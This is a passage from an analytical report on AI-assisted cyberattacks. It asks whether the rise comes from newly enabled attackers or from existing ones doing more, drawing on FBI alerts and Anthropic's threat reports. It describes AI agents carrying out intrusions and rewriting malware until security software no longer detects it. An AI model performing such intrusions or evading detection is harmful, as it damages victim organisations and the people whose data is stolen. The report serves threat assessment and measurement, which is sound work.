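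If each control panel belonged to a different new attacker, ARTEX would have enabled more than ten times as many people as the roughly 780 ransomware affiliates that LockBit's records imply. A one-to-one match is unlikely, because some panels belong to security researchers and one attacker can run several. But the count also misses panels on private networks or behind firewalls. The FBI's November alert gave a much lower figure, just over 1,600 early that month. The difference may be partly because the larger figure includes panels that had since gone offline.

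On 5 December, the FBI issued a broader warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which describes largely automated attacks on government, law enforcement and other critical sectors since at least October. It uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, as a presidential order requires. Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI announced no arrests and identified no groups. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said only that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Neither statement gives enough information to work out how many people were responsible.

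Google's threat intelligence researchers reported in September that criminals and state-sponsored attackers increasingly use AI to automate and scale attacks. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) emphasises the greater reach this gives attackers with few resources. That reach makes each of them more dangerous, but it doesn't necessarily mean there are more of them.

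### One hacker and 1,200 websites

A single attacker can now account for many incidents. Over a few weeks starting on 25 September 2026, one hacker's AI agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded at about 100 companies. The AI models cost about $5,000, or $50 per break-in (Forlini, 2026, *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*).

In SaferAI's baseline, a ransomware gang of about ten people makes 200 attempts a year. An analyst who didn't know who made the 1,200 attempts might infer from that rate that six gangs, or 60 people, had worked for a year, when one person had made them in a few weeks. Assessors who infer the number of attackers from the number of attacks therefore need a recent estimate of attempts per attacker, since AI can make an old one badly wrong.

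Low costs could also attract newcomers. In early 2026, access brokers charged an average of $439 for entry to a victim's network. If the hacker could have sold access from all 100 break-ins at that price, the sales would have brought in about $44,000, nearly nine times the cost of the AI models. Much of the access might have been worth less, and a wave of similar attacks would push the price down. Existing attackers also have the same incentive to do more, so the potential profit doesn't show which group's activity will grow faster.

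AI can also change which victims are worth attacking. *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking* (Shao, 2026) describes an attack on a software provider in which AI agents did nearly all the work and the attackers took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Attackers may be willing to spend a few dollars of computing on a company too small to justify a week of a skilled criminal's time. The same number of attackers could then attack many more companies.

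### People who seemed to depend on AI

Anthropic's two reports contain some of the most detailed descriptions of people who used AI in attacks. The first three rows in the table come from the 2025 report and the last two from the 2026 report.

| Attacker | Ability without AI | What AI supplied | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| British ransomware seller | Apparently unable to write encryption or other complex parts | Working ransomware | Packages on sale for $400–1,200; no victims reported |
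| North Korean remote workers | Apparently unable to write basic code or professional English | Code, job applications and messages to colleagues | Jobs at foreign technology companies under false identities |
| Data extortionist | Not known, but gave the AI a list of preferred methods | Much of the work of breaking in, sorting stolen data and writing ransom notes | Up to 17 or more organisations affected in a month; some demands above $500,000 |
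| French-speaking hacktivist | Not known | Help with a new exploit and management of several AI agents | Break-ins at political and media organisations; about 140,000 records stolen |
| Group in China that included two undergraduates | The two studied computing, and one had worked as an intern at a security company | Continuous searching for software flaws, and help with intrusions | About fifty organisations targeted; data on students and citizens stolen |

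The ransomware seller is the clearest example of an individual who gained a new ability. Anthropic found that the seller relied on Claude for nearly everything difficult, yet advertised on at least three criminal forums. Because the seller supplied others, the harm depends on the customers. Ransomware from several gangs was already available for free, so the customers may have gained convenience more than ability. Anthropic reports what the seller offered but not how many people bought it.

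The North Korean case could involve many more people. The government used to train its remote workers for years at elite universities, which limited how many it could send into foreign companies. Anthropic argues that AI has removed this limit, because people who struggle with basic programming can now pass interviews and keep their jobs. The state chooses the workers, so motive hardly matters.

The evidence for this is indirect, because Anthropic inferred the workers' lack of ability from their questions, which included requests to explain very common technical terms. Someone who asks for help might have managed without it, but questions this basic are hard to reconcile with years of technical training. The report doesn't give the number of new workers. It cites an FBI estimate that the scheme earns hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but that total doesn't separate newcomers from workers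 who already had the skills. Anthropic also thinks each worker can now hold several jobs simultaneously, so part of the growth may come from existing workers doing more.

The extortionist was probably not a beginner, since someone who can give an AI system a list of preferred attack methods presumably knows something about attacking networks. Anthropic concludes that AI let one person have the impact of a criminal team, which is an increase in that person's output.

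The hacktivist is harder to classify. Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning low-level hacktivists into advanced attackers, but doesn't describe anything this person had done before. An assessor can't call the hacktivist newly enabled without knowing whether the same person could have broken into political parties' systems in 2024.

One of the two students was already interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. Without AI, this student may have been unable to carry out the attacks in 2026 but able to do so after a few years of professional experience. A forecast for 2026 should count such a person as newly enabled, but a forecast for 2030 perhaps should not.

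### Skilled attackers who did more

The reports contain at least as many cases of established attackers. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a sophisticated espionage operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it describes in *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Guru and colleagues later gave this group the maximum risk score of 100. The group had used AI for 30 techniques, about as many as each of dozens of medium-risk users, but had linked them so that Claude could carry out much of the attack by itself.

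By 2026, Anthropic had found the same way of working among every class of attacker it investigated. One attacker was a Russian-speaking operation whose methods and targets resembled those of state espionage. It targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them connected to Ukraine or European governments, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. When security software detected its malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until it was no longer detected. Russian state hackers were a threat long before AI, so this operation is best explained as AI increasing the output of an existing kind of attacker.

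In another case, a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously broken into hotel booking and financial technology companies began targeting AI companies instead and attacked about thirty of them in four days. Like the bank thieves who moved to ransomware, this person would add to a count of attackers on AI companies but not to a count of all cybercriminals.

Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, probably did the most damage of the criminals in the 2026 report. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider and reached systems holding tens of millions of airline passenger records. These affiliates may be newcomers even though the group is well established. LockBit's records show that an old gang can take on many new affiliates, and Anthropic doesn't say when the ShinyHunters affiliates joined or what they had done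 before.

Judging by these cases, established groups did more harm than people who depended on AI for basic skills. But this comparison is biased, because Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases. Small frauds by beginners using AI would probably be left out, even if there were many of them.

### Data that could separate new attackers from busier ones

Governments and companies could answer the question much better with information that some of them already hold. The table lists four possible measures.

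| Measure | What it would show if newcomers were driving the rise | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| First-time offenders among people arrested | A larger share than in earlier years | Arrests come late, and experienced criminals may have no record |
| New identities on criminal forums | Faster growth | One person can use several names |
| Attacks per identified attacker | Little change while total attacks rise | Many attackers can leave the same traces |
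| Earlier activity of people banned by AI companies | More people with no history of attacks | Companies see only their own users |

The share of first-time offenders is useful only in comparison with earlier years. Suppose 1,000 people carry out attacks and 200 leave each year. If 200 newcomers replace them, 20% of attackers are new even though the population hasn't grown. If the population grows to 1,500, 700 attackers must be new, or 47%. Police who found that 47% of attackers were first-time offenders would learn little unless they knew that the earlier figure was about 20%.

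Arrests are also slow to reveal a change. Police arrested Blackhole's author about three years after it went on sale, so people who started attacking in autumn 2026 may not be arrested until 2029. The people police catch early may be unusually careless, which would make newcomers look more common than they are.

Criminal forums respond faster, but counting new names on them would overstate how many people have started attacking. The British ransomware seller advertised on three forums and could have been counted as three new criminals. AI may also make forums less useful for measuring new attackers, because someone who once had to join a forum to rent a tool or ask for advice can now download ARTEX or ask a chatbot. Steady forum membership would therefore be weak evidence that nobody new had started attacking.

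To calculate attacks per attacker, investigators have to work out which attacks came from the same person. Shared tools make this difficult, as they did with exploit kits. The FBI's advice for recognising ARTEX includes looking for the program's name in file names and network traffic, which identifies the tool but not its user. Anthropic says the sophistication of an attack is no longer a reliable guide to who is behind it, so an analyst could mistake one person with several AI agents for a gang.

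Two separate lists of attackers could help, through a method that biologists use to estimate animal populations. If the lists are independent, then

*estimated number of attackers = (people on list A × people on list B) / people on both lists*

Suppose police identify 300 attackers in a year, an AI company bans 400, and 60 people are on both lists. The estimate is then 2,000 attackers. The next year, the lists contain 450 and 500 people, with 75 on both, so the estimate rises to 3,000. If total attacks rose from 20,000 to 60,000, the number of attackers grew by half and attacks per attacker doubled from 10 to 20. On the logarithmic scale that SaferAI uses to compare factors, new attackers would account for about 37% of the growth.

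The main difficulty is that the lists would not be independent. Anthropic passes information about attackers to the authorities, so someone it bans is more likely to be on the police list too. If this raised the first year's overlap from 60 to 120, the estimate would fall from 2,000 attackers to 1,000. Investigators would need to remove people whom police found only through Anthropic's information.

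AI companies could also publish more about the accounts they ban. Guru and colleagues already have a skill rating for each of their 832 accounts, so Anthropic could report how many people at each skill level it banned in each half of the year and how many had a known history of attacks, and it could estimate the number of victims per person. These figures would exclude people who use stolen keys or run their own models, but they would show whether the increase in risky activity came from beginners or people who were already skilled.
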